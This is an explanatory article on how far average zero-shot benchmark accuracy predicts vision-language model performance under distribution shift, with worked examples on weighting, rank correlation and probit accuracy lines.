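# How far average zero-shot accuracy predicts vision-language model performance under distribution shift

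## What an average zero-shot score is and what it is asked to predict

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and returns text, a label or a score. Developers usually compare VLMs by zero-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers on a task for which the model received no task-specific training examples. They run every model on the same fixed set of tasks and rank the models by their average accuracy. Engineers choosing a model then use this average to predict how well it will do on their own images, which were taken with different cameras, in different places and in different weather than the test images. Researchers call such a systematic difference between training or test data and the data a model is used on a distribution shift.

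VLMs come in several families, and a score of 80% has a somewhat different meaning in each. CLIP-type models, named after OpenAI's CLIP, match images to captions. Generative VLMs, used in chat assistants that accept pictures, write an answer. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

### How each family gets its score

An encoder turns raw pixels or words into vectors, which are lists of numbers (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). A CLIP-type model has one encoder for images and one for text. Training uses image-caption pairs from the web (400 million for the original CLIP) and adjusts both encoders until an image's vector lies closer to its own caption's vector than to those of unrelated captions. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) describes this training for its own CLIP models.

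No list of classes enters that training. To classify, an evaluator writes one caption for each class, usually by putting the class name into a template such as "a photo of a ...", and the text encoder turns each caption into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the picture. The model's answer is the class whose caption lies closest to the image:

predicted class = the class c with the largest cos(image vector, caption vector of c)

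Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A new task needs only new captions, so the method requires no training on that task. But the resulting accuracy depends on the captions as well as the model. Gadre and colleagues note that prompts and class names can change results significantly, so they reuse the original CLIP templates where possible and otherwise borrow prompts from another dataset. For example, they classify house numbers from street photographs with the prompts written for handwritten digits. The rule always returns a class from the list, even when none of the captions describes the object.

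A generative VLM receives the image, the question and lettered options, and writes free text. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) documents how replies are scored in the open toolkit behind the OpenVLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of generative VLMs. A script first looks for an option's letter or wording in the reply. If it finds neither, a second language model can match the reply to the option closest in meaning. The item then scores 1 if the chosen option is correct and 0 otherwise. Blind guessing earns 1/N on average on a question with N options, and the order of the options affects many models' answers. The toolkit therefore also offers a stricter mode that rotates the options N times and gives credit only if the model answers all N versions correctly. With four options, independent guesses have a 1 in 4 chance of earning credit under plain scoring and a 1 in 256 chance under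 rotation. A model that always answers "A" drops from about 25% to zero. Two published accuracies on the same questions are therefore comparable only if both teams used the same mode.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs robot actions rather than a written answer, so its score is the share of trials in which it completes the task. In each trial, the evaluator puts a real or simulated robot in a starting position, gives an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and lets the model act until it finishes or time runs out. Trials are slow, so there are often few of them. With 50 trials and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points. Small errors can also accumulate, because each movement changes the next camera image. If a task took 100 steps and each went right independently with probability 0.99, the robot would succeed 37% of the time; at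 0.98, it would succeed 13% of the time. Real robots can recover from a slip, so these figures only illustrate how sharply success can fall as errors per step increase. Many teams also fine-tune a VLA on demonstrations from the test environment, and its success rate there is then not a zero-shot score.

### What goes into an average

DataComp is a competition in assembling training data. Participants choose the image-caption pairs, and fixed code trains a CLIP model on them. The model is then scored on 38 tasks, of which 35 involve classification and three involve matching images with text. Their subjects range from flowers, pets, aircraft and traffic signs to satellite images and slides of cancerous tissue. One task is ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class test of object recognition, and six more use datasets designed to test whether ImageNet models generalise. These seven make up 18% of the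 average's weight, and other datasets among the 38 also test object recognition.

The 38 entries in the average use different metrics. Twenty-seven are plain accuracies and four are accuracies averaged over classes. The others include an F1 score for animals in camera-trap photographs, recall for caption retrieval, and three worst-group accuracies. Two of those three are for the worst region in a dataset, and the third is for the worst income group. On five tasks, every model that Gadre and colleagues evaluated performed close to random guessing. Uniform guessing on those five would add about 4 points to the 38-task average. Gadre and colleagues also averaged over the other 33 tasks, saw no substantial qualitative difference in their results, and kept the full list.

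Ok, Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, write the usual calculation in two steps. The score of model m on benchmark b, s(m,b), is the mean over that benchmark's items. The benchmark average is the mean over the B benchmarks:

average(m) = [s(m,1) + s(m,2) + ... + s(m,B)] / B

Every benchmark has weight 1/B, whatever its size. In DataComp a distance-estimation task with 711 images counts as much as a scene-recognition task with 108,754, so one image of the former has about 153 times the influence of one of the latter. Expected accuracy in use follows the same formula with other weights, w(1) to w(B), which add up to 1 and state how often each kind of task occurs. The gap between the two has a simple form:

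accuracy in use − benchmark average = B × covariance of w(b) and s(m,b)

If a user works mostly on tasks where the model is weak, the covariance between the user's task weights and the model's scores is negative, and the average overstates the accuracy that user will see. The average matches the user's accuracy when the user weights all tasks equally, when the model scores the same on every task, or when weights and scores are uncorrelated. Equal weighting is therefore an assumption about how the model will be used, and the 38 tasks were not chosen by surveying users.

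For generative VLMs, the OpenVLM Leaderboard averages eight benchmarks by default. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same eight when it compares general ability with the recognition of fine-grained categories. Duan and colleagues call this average "a reliable indicator of the general capabilities" of such models. In their September 2025 table, OpenAI's GPT-5 and JT-VL-Chat-V3.0 tie at 79.9.

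| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 | JT-VL-Chat-V3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench v1.1 | all-round ability | 86.6 | 87.5 |
| MMStar | questions selected against data leakage | 75.7 | 82.1 |
| MMMU | examination questions from many subjects | 81.8 | 68.7 |
| MathVista | mathematics with figures | 81.9 | 72.8 |
| HallusionBench | hallucination and visual illusion | 65.2 | 64.4 |
| AI2D | diagrams | 89.5 | 88.3 |
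| OCRBench (rescaled to 100) | reading text in images | 80.7 | 95.0 |
| MMVet | open questions, graded by GPT-4 | 77.6 | 80.3 |
| Average | | 79.9 | 79.9 |

The choice between these two models should depend on the task. Someone who wants to read shipping labels would lose 14 points by choosing GPT-5 over its rival, while someone who wants help with exam questions would lose 13 points by choosing the rival.

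Equally weighted benchmarks do not influence the ranking equally either. Among the ten best models in the same table, MMBench scores span 2.1 points and MMMU scores span 19.4, so MMMU has far more effect on which model ranks first. MMBench makes up an eighth of the average, even though AIMS's *MMBench V1.1 recorded answers*, a Stanford lab's release of item-level results for 251 models, lists it as saturated.

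A newer ranking by Duan and colleagues, compiled up to February 2026 on unpublished test sets, scores models on five abilities and shows a similar spread within a single model's scores: Claude Opus 4.6 scores 91.97 on creative tasks and 36.5 on spatial understanding. In this ranking, the weights behind the average are unclear. GPT-5.4's listed average is 51.55, but the mean of its five ability scores is 52.74, so the listed average is not an equally weighted mean of the five.

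The order of models can depend on the choice of tasks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the top 20 models of the OpenVLM Leaderboard in all 190 pairs, on a wider set of 29 datasets. In 40.5% of the pairs, removing at most a fifth of the datasets could reverse the order. In 20.5%, the model with the higher mean won on no more than 60% of the datasets. A third check looked for gaps that were tiny relative to the variation across datasets, and 42.1% of the pairs failed at least one of the three. The removal test searches for the smallest set of datasets that flips the result, so it shows the worst case and doesn't estimate the effect of an ordinary change of use. But an application can easily omit five of the 29 kinds of task, which then have zero weight for that application.

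Adding benchmarks to the average helps less than one might expect. On HELM MMLU, a text-only exam in 57 subjects, Oh found about the same rate of failures with 7 subjects as with all 57. For VLMs, a likely reason is that many benchmarks provide much of the same information. Ok and colleagues scored 30 models on 43 benchmarks in 18 categories of ability and found that five underlying patterns account for 97.6% of the variation in the table of models by categories, measured by sums of squares. Adding another chart-reading test therefore mostly gives chart reading more weight in the average.

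### How the images in use can differ

The weights represent how often each kind of task occurs. Distribution shift can also change a model's score on a task in several ways, even if the task keeps the same name.

Fog, motion blur, sensor noise and heavy compression change image quality but leave the object and its label the same. A change of style replaces photographs with drawings, cartoons or sculptures of the same things, as in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, two of DataComp's 38 tasks. Viewpoint changes when the camera looks from above or behind, or when somebody moves a robot's camera by a few centimetres. ObjectNet, another of the 38 tasks, shows household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

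A model's accuracy can vary by place because things that share a name look different across the world. DataComp includes GeoDE, which tests object recognition across six world regions, and Dollar Street, which covers homes at different income levels.

A distribution shift can change how common each class is without changing what the images in each class look like. Suppose a model recognises 95% of cars and 60% of bicycles. Its accuracy is 91.5% on a street with nine cars to every bicycle and 77.5% on a street where the two are equally common, even though it recognises each class equally well on both streets. Accuracy averaged over classes is 77.5% on both, so whether this shift changes the score depends on the metric.

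Context is misleading when a feature that usually appears with one class appears with another. If most training photographs of waterbirds show water in the background, a model may rely partly on the water and so have trouble classifying a duck on a lawn. Average accuracy can still be high if such images are rare in the test set.

Real changes of setting often combine several of these shifts. Moving a wildlife camera to a new forest changes the background, angle, lighting and mix of species, so we can't tell from a drop in accuracy alone which change caused it.

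An average may also include many shifted datasets but omit the relevant kind of shift. DataComp's 38 tasks cover changes in style, viewpoint and place, but none uses foggy, blurred or noisy copies of photographs. The eight OpenVLM benchmarks differ mainly in the ability they test (mathematics, diagrams, text) and hardly at all in the condition of their images.

### Level, order and worst condition

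People mean more than one thing when they say that an average predicts performance on a target, the setting where the model will be used.

A hospital that requires 85% accuracy needs a forecast of a model's actual accuracy. Testing such a forecast requires models with scores on both the familiar test and labelled target data. Researchers fit a rule to those pairs of scores, then measure its error in percentage points on models left out of the fit. Ok and colleagues run a small study of this kind, predicting a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others. The error falls as more models are included in the fit.

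A team that has already decided to deploy one of four models needs to know only how they rank. Rank correlation measures how well two tests agree on the ranking. It is 1 when both tests put the models in the same order and -1 when one order is the reverse of the other. It ignores how high the scores are, so it is 1 for three models that score 90, 80 and 70 on the benchmark and 60, 50 and 40 on the target, even though each benchmark score overestimates the target score by 30 points.

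The choice of models matters as much as the correlation coefficient. Ok and colleagues found five benchmarks that reproduce the ranking of 231 models over 14 benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.988. But the five belong to the 14, so some of the agreement is built in, and the 231 models include weak ones that almost any test would separate from the strong ones. The buyer's candidates usually score close together near the top. On HELM MMLU, Oh found that comparisons were most fragile among the ten best models and less so as the list grew to 60. The range of models also needs checking for the correlations that Gadre and colleagues report for DataComp's average.

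An operator of delivery robots may care mainly about the condition in which the system does worst. On this the average carries almost no information, and one can show how little. If the mean over k conditions is M and no score can exceed 100, then

worst score ≥ kM − 100(k − 1)

A mean accuracy of 80% over five conditions can hide a complete failure in one of them, because four perfect scores and one zero average exactly 80%. With 38 conditions, the mean would have to exceed 97.4% to rule out a complete failure in one. Assessing the worst condition therefore requires a separate score for each condition that might matter, with enough images or trials in each. Worst-case measures are calculated from these scores.

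### A worked example with two models

Suppose two invented models are tested under five equally weighted conditions. Model A scores 90 in four of them and 40 in the fifth, say night-time images. Model B scores 78 in all five. A's mean is 80 and B's is 78, so A ranks first.

Let w be the share of night-time images in actual use. B's expected score is 78 whatever w may be. A's is

90(1 − w) + 40w = 90 − 50w

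The two models are equally accurate when 50w = 12, or w = 0.24. The benchmark has five equal shares, so its w is 0.20 and it ranks A higher. A user with 10% night-time images should expect 85 from A, and the ranking is correct for that user. At 30%, A falls to 75 and the ranking is wrong.

A has mixed results on Oh's checks. It passes one by outscoring B in four of the five conditions. But removing one of those four lowers A's mean to 77.5, below B's 78, which reverses their order.

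Measurement error makes the break-even share uncertain. If A's score of 40 comes from 100 night-time images, its standard error is about 5 points. The break-even share would be 0.22 if the true score were 35, and 0.27 if it were 45. A user whose own share is between those values cannot tell from these data which model to choose, and would do better to label more night-time images.

Differences in harm between mistakes can move the threshold further than sampling error does. If a mistake at night does twice the harm of a mistake by day, A's expected harm per 100 images is 10(1 − w) + 120w and B's is 22(1 − w) + 44w. The two are equal at w = 12/88, or about 0.14, so B would now be the better choice even at the benchmark's own weights.

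The calculation also assumes that the scores carry over to the user's own camera, so that A still gets 90 by day. If all of A's scores fell by 5 points there while B's stayed the same, the break-even share would drop from 0.24 to 0.14, with day and night errors counted equally. In the original example, A's expected score falls by half a point for each percentage point of night-time images added, and B overtakes A at 24%. The worst-condition score is 40 for A and 78 for B whatever the value of w, as long as it is above zero.

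## Testing whether the average ranks models correctly on one target dataset

In the night-time example, the evaluator knew both models' scores in every condition. An engineer more often starts with a published table of scores for many models and one labelled dataset that resembles the images in use, such as satellite or wildlife camera photographs. If the models tested on that dataset rank in the same order there as they do by average score on the other datasets, the engineer has some reason to trust the average for models not yet tested on it.

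### The procedure

The table has one row per model and one column per dataset. The target's column has to come out of the average first, because otherwise the target partly correlates with itself. With B datasets, the remaining average is

average without target(m) = [B × average(m) − s(m,target)] / (B − 1)

The evaluator then ranks the models once by this average and once by their target scores. If d(m) is the difference between model m's two ranks, and there are n models and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

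rank correlation = 1 − 6 × [sum of all d(m)²] / [n(n² − 1)]

The last step is to repeat the calculation with only the models the engineer would consider deploying, because including clearly weak models raises the correlation.

The correlation between two rankings is unstable when they include few models. Even if the rankings are unrelated, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten models. A single model can also change the result substantially. With nine models, if the one ranked first by the average comes last on the target and the other eight keep their order, the correlation is 0.4 instead of 1. Recomputing the correlation with each model left out in turn shows how much it depends on any one of them.

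A rank correlation is easier to interpret as the percentage of model pairs ranked in the right order, which would be 50% by chance. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is the share of pairs that two lists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.25 means that the lists agree on 62.5% of pairs. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a Spearman correlation of 0.26 corresponds to about 59% of pairs in the right order, 0.49 to about 67%, and 0.99 to about 96%.

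An engineer who will deploy only one model also needs to know how much a wrong choice would lower the target score. This loss is the highest target score among the listed models minus the target score of the model that the average ranks first.

### Retrieval as the target in DataComp

Gadre and colleagues trained their CLIP models at four budgets, from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs seen during training, and tried several ways of filtering the pairs at each budget. Their summary lists 25 of these models. Suppose the target is retrieval, meaning the mean score on the three tasks that match images with text. The average then covers the other 35 tasks, and the published scores give these results:

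| Pairs seen in training | Models | Rank correlation of average and retrieval | Retrieval points lost by choosing the average's top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 7 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| 128 million | 7 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 1.28 billion | 7 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 12.8 billion | 4 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| All budgets | 25 | about 0.97 | 1.2 |

(Rounding in the published scores leaves the order of two models at 128 million pairs open. Where the paper's summary and full tables disagree, the figures here follow the full tables.)

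The correlation across all 25 models is about 0.97, far higher than at any single budget. Every model at one budget beats every model at the budget below, both on the average and on retrieval, so the average correctly ranks all 231 pairs of models from different budgets, out of 300 possible pairs. An engineer who can use the largest budget is choosing among the last four models, where the correlation is 0.40, and a correlation based on so few models is weak evidence.

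The loss column does not follow the correlation closely. At 1.28 billion pairs the correlation is only 0.61, but the same model ranks first on both the average and retrieval, so choosing by the average loses nothing. Lower down, the two rankings differ. One filter keeps the 30% of pairs whose image and caption match best according to an existing CLIP model. Another, modelled on the public dataset LAION-2B, keeps pairs with English captions and a matching score above a fixed threshold. The first gives the better 38-task average (0.529 against 0.501), and the second gives the better retrieval score (0.495 against 0.466). Someone choosing between these two for an image search engine would lose about 3 points on retrieval by following the average. Removing retrieval from the average makes the mismatch slightly larger, because the first filter's lead grows from 2.8 points to 3.3 on the remaining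 35 tasks.

### How a correlation of 0.99 arises

Gadre and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy over all 38 tasks. But ImageNet accuracy's correlation with accuracy on individual datasets varied substantially and was sometimes negative. The range of models explains part of this contrast, since ImageNet accuracy runs from 2.5% to 79.2% in the summary of 25 models.

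The effect of a narrower range has a standard formula. Suppose two scores have correlation r over a full panel and a straight-line relation with even scatter. If the candidates' spread on the first score is only a fraction u of the panel's, their correlation is

r(candidates) = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.99 and u = 0.1, this comes to 0.57. Setting u to 0.1 is realistic here because the four models with the largest budget span about 7 points on ImageNet, compared with about 77 for all 25 models.

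The 38-task average that Gadre and colleagues compared with ImageNet accuracy also includes ImageNet itself and the six datasets built to test ImageNet models. If accuracies on those seven were perfectly correlated, and the other 31 tasks had the same variance but were uncorrelated with them and with one another, ImageNet accuracy would still correlate with the average at 7/√(49 + 31), or 0.78, while predicting none of the 31. The real tasks are related, so this calculation doesn't estimate the inflation in DataComp, but it shows that overlap alone can produce a high correlation.

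The same overlap is common in work on shortening benchmarks. *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) rates each of 26 benchmarks by how well it reproduces the average rank of 27 models over all accessible benchmarks, including the one being rated. Ok and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.988 with the overall ranking using five selected benchmarks out of 14, but five benchmarks drawn at random averaged about 0.97 in their own control. Such a high correlation with the overall ranking is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark predicts anything outside the collection.

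Low correlations need checking too, because noise in the target accuracies can cause them. Gadre and colleagues found that where ImageNet's correlation with a dataset was close to zero, the models often scored close to random guessing on that dataset. Nearly all of the differences between such models are luck, so no average could predict their order. Measurement error also lowers the correlation, but by less. If the candidates' true target accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and each measured accuracy has an independent error of 2 points, even a perfect predictor of true accuracy would correlate at only about 0.71 with the measurements. An accuracy near 50% measured on 600 images has an error of about that size. Because all models answer the same images, some of the error is shared and cancels, so the correlation usually falls by less than this example suggests.

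### An average that follows ImageNet and misses satellite images

Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025), in *LR0.FM*, tested 66 models from ten families, CLIP among them, on very small images. They shrank the pictures in 15 datasets to as little as 16×16 pixels, enlarged them again to the size each model expects, and ran zero-shot classification. Their measure of robustness is the share of its full-resolution accuracy that a model keeps:

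robustness = accuracy at 16×16 / accuracy at full resolution

The test compared the models' order by mean robustness over the 15 datasets with their order on each dataset alone. The rank correlation was 0.99 with ImageNet, 0.88 with DTD (textures), 0.56 with ImageNet-A (photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong) and 0.26 with EuroSAT (satellite images in ten classes). The average was therefore of little use for ranking models on the satellite images. It matched the ImageNet order almost exactly because most of the 15 datasets follow that order and together outweigh the exceptions.

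Even a correlation of 0.26 is slightly too high, because EuroSAT is one of the 15 datasets in the average. If all the datasets had the same spread and the other 14 were perfectly correlated with each other, leaving EuroSAT out of the average would lower the correlation to about 0.19.

Pathak and colleagues responded by using an optimiser to search for new dataset weights, each between 0.1 and 1, that maximised a sum of five rank correlations. The sum counted the new average's correlations with ImageNet-A and EuroSAT at full value, and its correlations with ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and DTD multiplied by 0.95. The correlation with EuroSAT rose from 0.26 to 0.49 and that with ImageNet-A from 0.56 to 0.68, but the mean correlation over all 15 datasets fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.87.

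That is a good trade for anyone who wants one ranking to represent all 15 datasets, but it helps much less in choosing a model for satellite images. Pathak and colleagues measured the improvement on the same 66 models whose EuroSAT results the optimiser had used, so 0.49 shows how well the weights fit those results, not how well they would predict new ones. An engineer who has those results can rank the models by them directly. The weights would be useful if they also improved the ranking of new models, or the ranking on a second satellite dataset, and testing that requires models or datasets that the optimiser did not use.

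Scores near chance cause a separate problem for this measure. On a dataset of aircraft types where guessing gets 1%, one version of the model ALBEF scored 2.7% at full resolution and 1% at 16×16 pixels. Its robustness is therefore 37%, among the highest values in the comparison, although it could hardly recognise aircraft in the first place. Pathak and colleagues multiply robustness by a factor that shrinks towards zero as full-resolution accuracy approaches chance:

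corrected robustness = robustness × (1 − e^(−200E²))

Here E is full-resolution accuracy minus chance accuracy, both as fractions. ALBEF's E is 0.017, so the factor is about 0.06 and the corrected robustness is 2%. The factor is 0.86 for a model 10 points above chance and almost 1 for a model 30 points above chance. Pathak and colleagues chose the constant 200 by judgement, as a compromise between 100, which penalises even models about 20 points above chance, and 500, which penalises only models very close to chance.

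Even after the correction, a more robust model can be less accurate on small images. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 40% has a robustness of 50%, and one that falls from 50% to 30% has a robustness of 60%, but the first recognises more of the small images. An engineer with low-resolution cameras should therefore rank candidates by their accuracy at that resolution.

### When only strong models remain

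Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, carried out the comparison among strong models directly. They took 19 image-recognition architectures with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and tested them on six datasets that experts had collected for practical purposes. Over all 19 there seemed to be strong linear trends between ImageNet accuracy and the target scores. Among the models above 70% on ImageNet, little of this was left:

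| Target | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Target points gained per 10 ImageNet points |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.05 | 0.0 |

If the relation were a straight line, dropping the weak models would lower the correlation but leave the slope about the same. On four of the six targets, the slope among strong models (last column) is 0.05 or less, so the relation itself seems to flatten there. A correlation alone can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how much accuracy on the target rises. Melanoma has the highest correlation of the six, but a model 10 points better on ImageNet scores only half a point higher on Melanoma.

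A flat line can also mean that every model has reached the best possible score. Fang and colleagues checked for this by comparing their results with those of public competitions on the same data. On the eye images, the winning entry's agreement with the doctors' grades was 0.936, where 1 is perfect. Fang and colleagues brought two old architectures, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, to 0.896 and 0.890 by adding training data, larger images and more varied image alterations. These changes still helped on a task where newer architectures had stopped raising scores, and the deeper ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-50.

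Fang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on training images from each target and tuned the training settings extensively, so these were not zero-shot models. Fine-tuning lets a weak starting model catch up, which probably compresses the differences between architectures. For the camera-trap images, the test pictures came from the same locations as the training pictures, so that experiment did not include a change of location. The study is good evidence that a strong correlation over a wide range can vanish among the leading models, but its six coefficients are not estimates for zero-shot CLIP-type models.

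*BioBench* (2025) finds a similar collapse on scientific images. Its tasks include classifying pressed plants, classifying animals in camera-trap pictures and recognizing individual beluga whales. Among models above 75% on ImageNet, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on the scientific tasks falls below 0.25. The benchmark plots how the correlation changes as the minimum ImageNet accuracy rises, which is good practice for any such test because the result at a single cut-off could be due to chance. But raising the minimum leaves fewer models, so the correlation is least certain at the highest cut-offs.

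### Targets on which the order holds

Rankings can be very stable when the target is close to the reference. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compares models that learned from unlabelled images. Their accuracy on ImageNet correlates at 0.99 with their accuracy on both ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes, and ReaL, a version of ImageNet with corrected labels. The correlation drops to about 0.6 for artistic renditions, sketches, and photographs chosen to fool classifiers. The caution about range applies here too, because these accuracy correlations cover the whole set of models.

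*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a philosophical study of what benchmarks measure, reviews further evidence that accuracy often drops a great deal on new data while the ranking of models stays nearly the same. One of its examples compares six learning algorithms that had each brought progress on ImageNet. When researchers trained them on an alternative dataset called ImageNot, they made similar gains. This shows that a ranking can hold despite a large change in images when each model is retrained on the new ones, but a company that downloads a finished VLM does no such retraining.

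*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), a more recent study of generative VLMs, ranks models separately on ten groups of organisms, such as birds, fish and mammals. Among nine of the groups, every pair of rankings correlates between 0.81 and 0.98, so a test on birds would be a reasonable guide to fish. The ranking on gymnosperms, mostly conifers that look very much alike, correlates at only about 0.4 with the others. The study attributes this to one specialist model that behaves very differently from the general-purpose models on those trees. The low correlation is relevant to a botanist who is considering the specialist. Otherwise, the botanist should recompute the correlation without that model.

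### Predicting a benchmark from the others

A stricter test than correlation is to predict the left-out score itself. Ok and colleagues did this for four benchmarks of generative VLMs, using the other scores in the OpenVLM data as inputs. Their predictor is ridge regression, a weighted sum of the inputs with a penalty that keeps the weights small. They fitted it on some of the models, predicted the target score of the rest, and repeated this over 30 random splits. The mean absolute errors, in percentage points, were:

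| Left-out benchmark | Fitted on 1 model | On 16 models | On the most models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMT-Bench (many kinds of task) | 11.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 (128 models) |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 11.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 (128 models) |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 16.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 (128 models) |
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | 21.1 | 12.3 | 10.2 (64 models) |

With only one model to learn from, the regression can do little more than repeat that model's score, so the first column is roughly the typical difference between two models drawn at random. Predicting from the other benchmarks makes the error half to two thirds smaller. An error of 4 points is small enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but the leading models often differ by less. For two similar models the errors may partly cancel, which would make their order easier to predict than their scores.

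Doubling the number of models in the fit from 64 to 128 barely reduces the error, which stays at 3.9 for MMT-Bench and falls by at most 0.3 points for BLINK and ScienceQA. The remaining error probably comes from both measurement noise and abilities that the other benchmarks do not test.

The random splits also make the task easier than it would be with a new model. In the panel of 231 models that Ok and colleagues used for ranking, 178 belong to a family with at least one other member, so a random split usually puts relatives of a test model into the fitting data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) shows why this matters. It fills in missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 text-only and vision-language benchmarks. The method works because a model's scores can largely be predicted from two numbers for the model and two for each benchmark. It cannot reliably predict scores for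 a model whose profile has no close neighbour in the table, and it has not been tested on robotics benchmarks. To test the prediction on an unfamiliar developer's model, a buyer should leave whole families out of the fitting data at a time.

Outside VLMs, Piérard, Deliège and colleagues (2025) ran a leave-one-out test designed for rankings in *A Methodology to Evaluate Strategies Predicting Rankings on Unseen Domains*. They studied 40 methods of background subtraction, which separates moving objects from a static scene, on 53 videos. Using the ranking from one video to predict the ranking on another gave a mean Kendall's tau of about 0.25, which means about 62.5% of pairs of methods were in the right order. For some pairs of videos, the correlation was negative.

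Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) go further in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, calling it impossible to predict performance on a new dataset. They cite the background-subtraction study, which shares two authors with their chapter, and an earlier paper on how fragile benchmark comparisons are. Neither supports such a general claim, and the VLM results of Ok and colleagues are evidence against it. The chapter is still right to advise that, where the stakes are high, an independent body should keep a test set that developers never see.

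Piérard and colleagues provide the most useful result for choosing an average. They predicted the ranking on each video from the other 52 and scored the predictions under many weightings of missed and false detections. One experiment compared ten strategies that averaged performances, scores or ranks, either over all the other videos or only over those in the same category, such as night scenes or bad weather. Averaging ranks within the category gave the best mean correlation for 83.8% of the weightings. An engineer with satellite images could try the same with VLMs by averaging ranks over other satellite datasets only, and could test this by predicting the ranking on each of those datasets from the rest.

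## Predicting accuracy on shifted data from accuracy on familiar data

For many image classifiers, accuracy on one familiar test set predicts accuracy on shifted images much better than the ridge regressions predicted left-out benchmarks. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on pairs of test sets for the same task. The reference test set in each pair came from the same source as the training images, and the shifted test set came from elsewhere. Most models were less accurate on the shifted set, but for many pairs the reference accuracy predicted the size of the drop almost exactly.

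### Fitting the line and reading off a prediction

Each model becomes a point in a plot, with its reference accuracy on the horizontal axis and its shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. Before fitting a line, the evaluator converts both accuracies with the probit function:

probit(x) = Φ⁻¹(x)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probit of an accuracy of 84% is about 1, because about 84% of a bell curve lies below one standard deviation above its mean. The probit of 50% is 0, and that of 97.7% is 2. The line is then

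probit(shifted accuracy) = a × probit(reference accuracy) + b

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a trend in plain percentages usually has to bend near the top. The probit transform removes much of this bend by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) compares linear fits on the two scales for 66 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2. Switching from plain accuracies to the probit scale raises the share of variation explained from 98.8% to 99.8% and reduces the largest error from 4.4 points to 1 point.

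Suppose the fitted line has slope a = 1 and intercept b = −0.35 (both invented). A model with 76% reference accuracy has a probit of 0.71. Subtracting 0.35 leaves 0.36, and Φ(0.36) is 0.64, so the line predicts 64% accuracy on the shifted set. The same line predicts 36% for a model with 50% reference accuracy and 82% for one with 90%. The predicted drop shrinks from 14 points at 50% reference accuracy to 12 at 76% and 8 at 90%, even though all three models lie on the same line.

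### Which shifts follow a line

The share of variation that a line explains is called R². For the shifts with the clearest trends, Miller and colleagues report these values on the probit scale:

| Reference test set | What differs in the shifted test set | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | new pictures collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
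| CIFAR-10 | pictures from another source (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | new photographs collected in the same way (ImageNetV2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | later years, accuracy in the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera-trap photographs | other cameras, models pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
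| Camera-trap photographs | other cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

An R² is easier to judge as an error in percentage points. Suppose the models' shifted accuracies are centered on 64% with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, so that about two thirds of them lie between 44% and 80%. A prediction near 64% is then typically off by about 1 point at an R² of 0.996, 6 points at 0.88 and 13 points at 0.54. The camera-trap models trained from scratch follow a trend, but it is too loose to forecast one model's accuracy.

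Changes to the training recipe mostly moved models along the line. On CIFAR-10, older methods such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression fell on the same line as neural networks, as did models trained on as little as 1% of the images or stopped early in training. An engineer can therefore draw such a line partly from small models that take little compute to train.

Miller and colleagues tested models that classify whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and found no precise trend between accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals and accuracy on slides from a new one. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals' slides, accuracy on the new hospital's slides ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this spread, but strong random alteration of the training images reduced it. The hospitals stain and scan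 tissue differently, and accuracy on familiar slides gave little indication of whether a model had come to depend on one hospital's methods.

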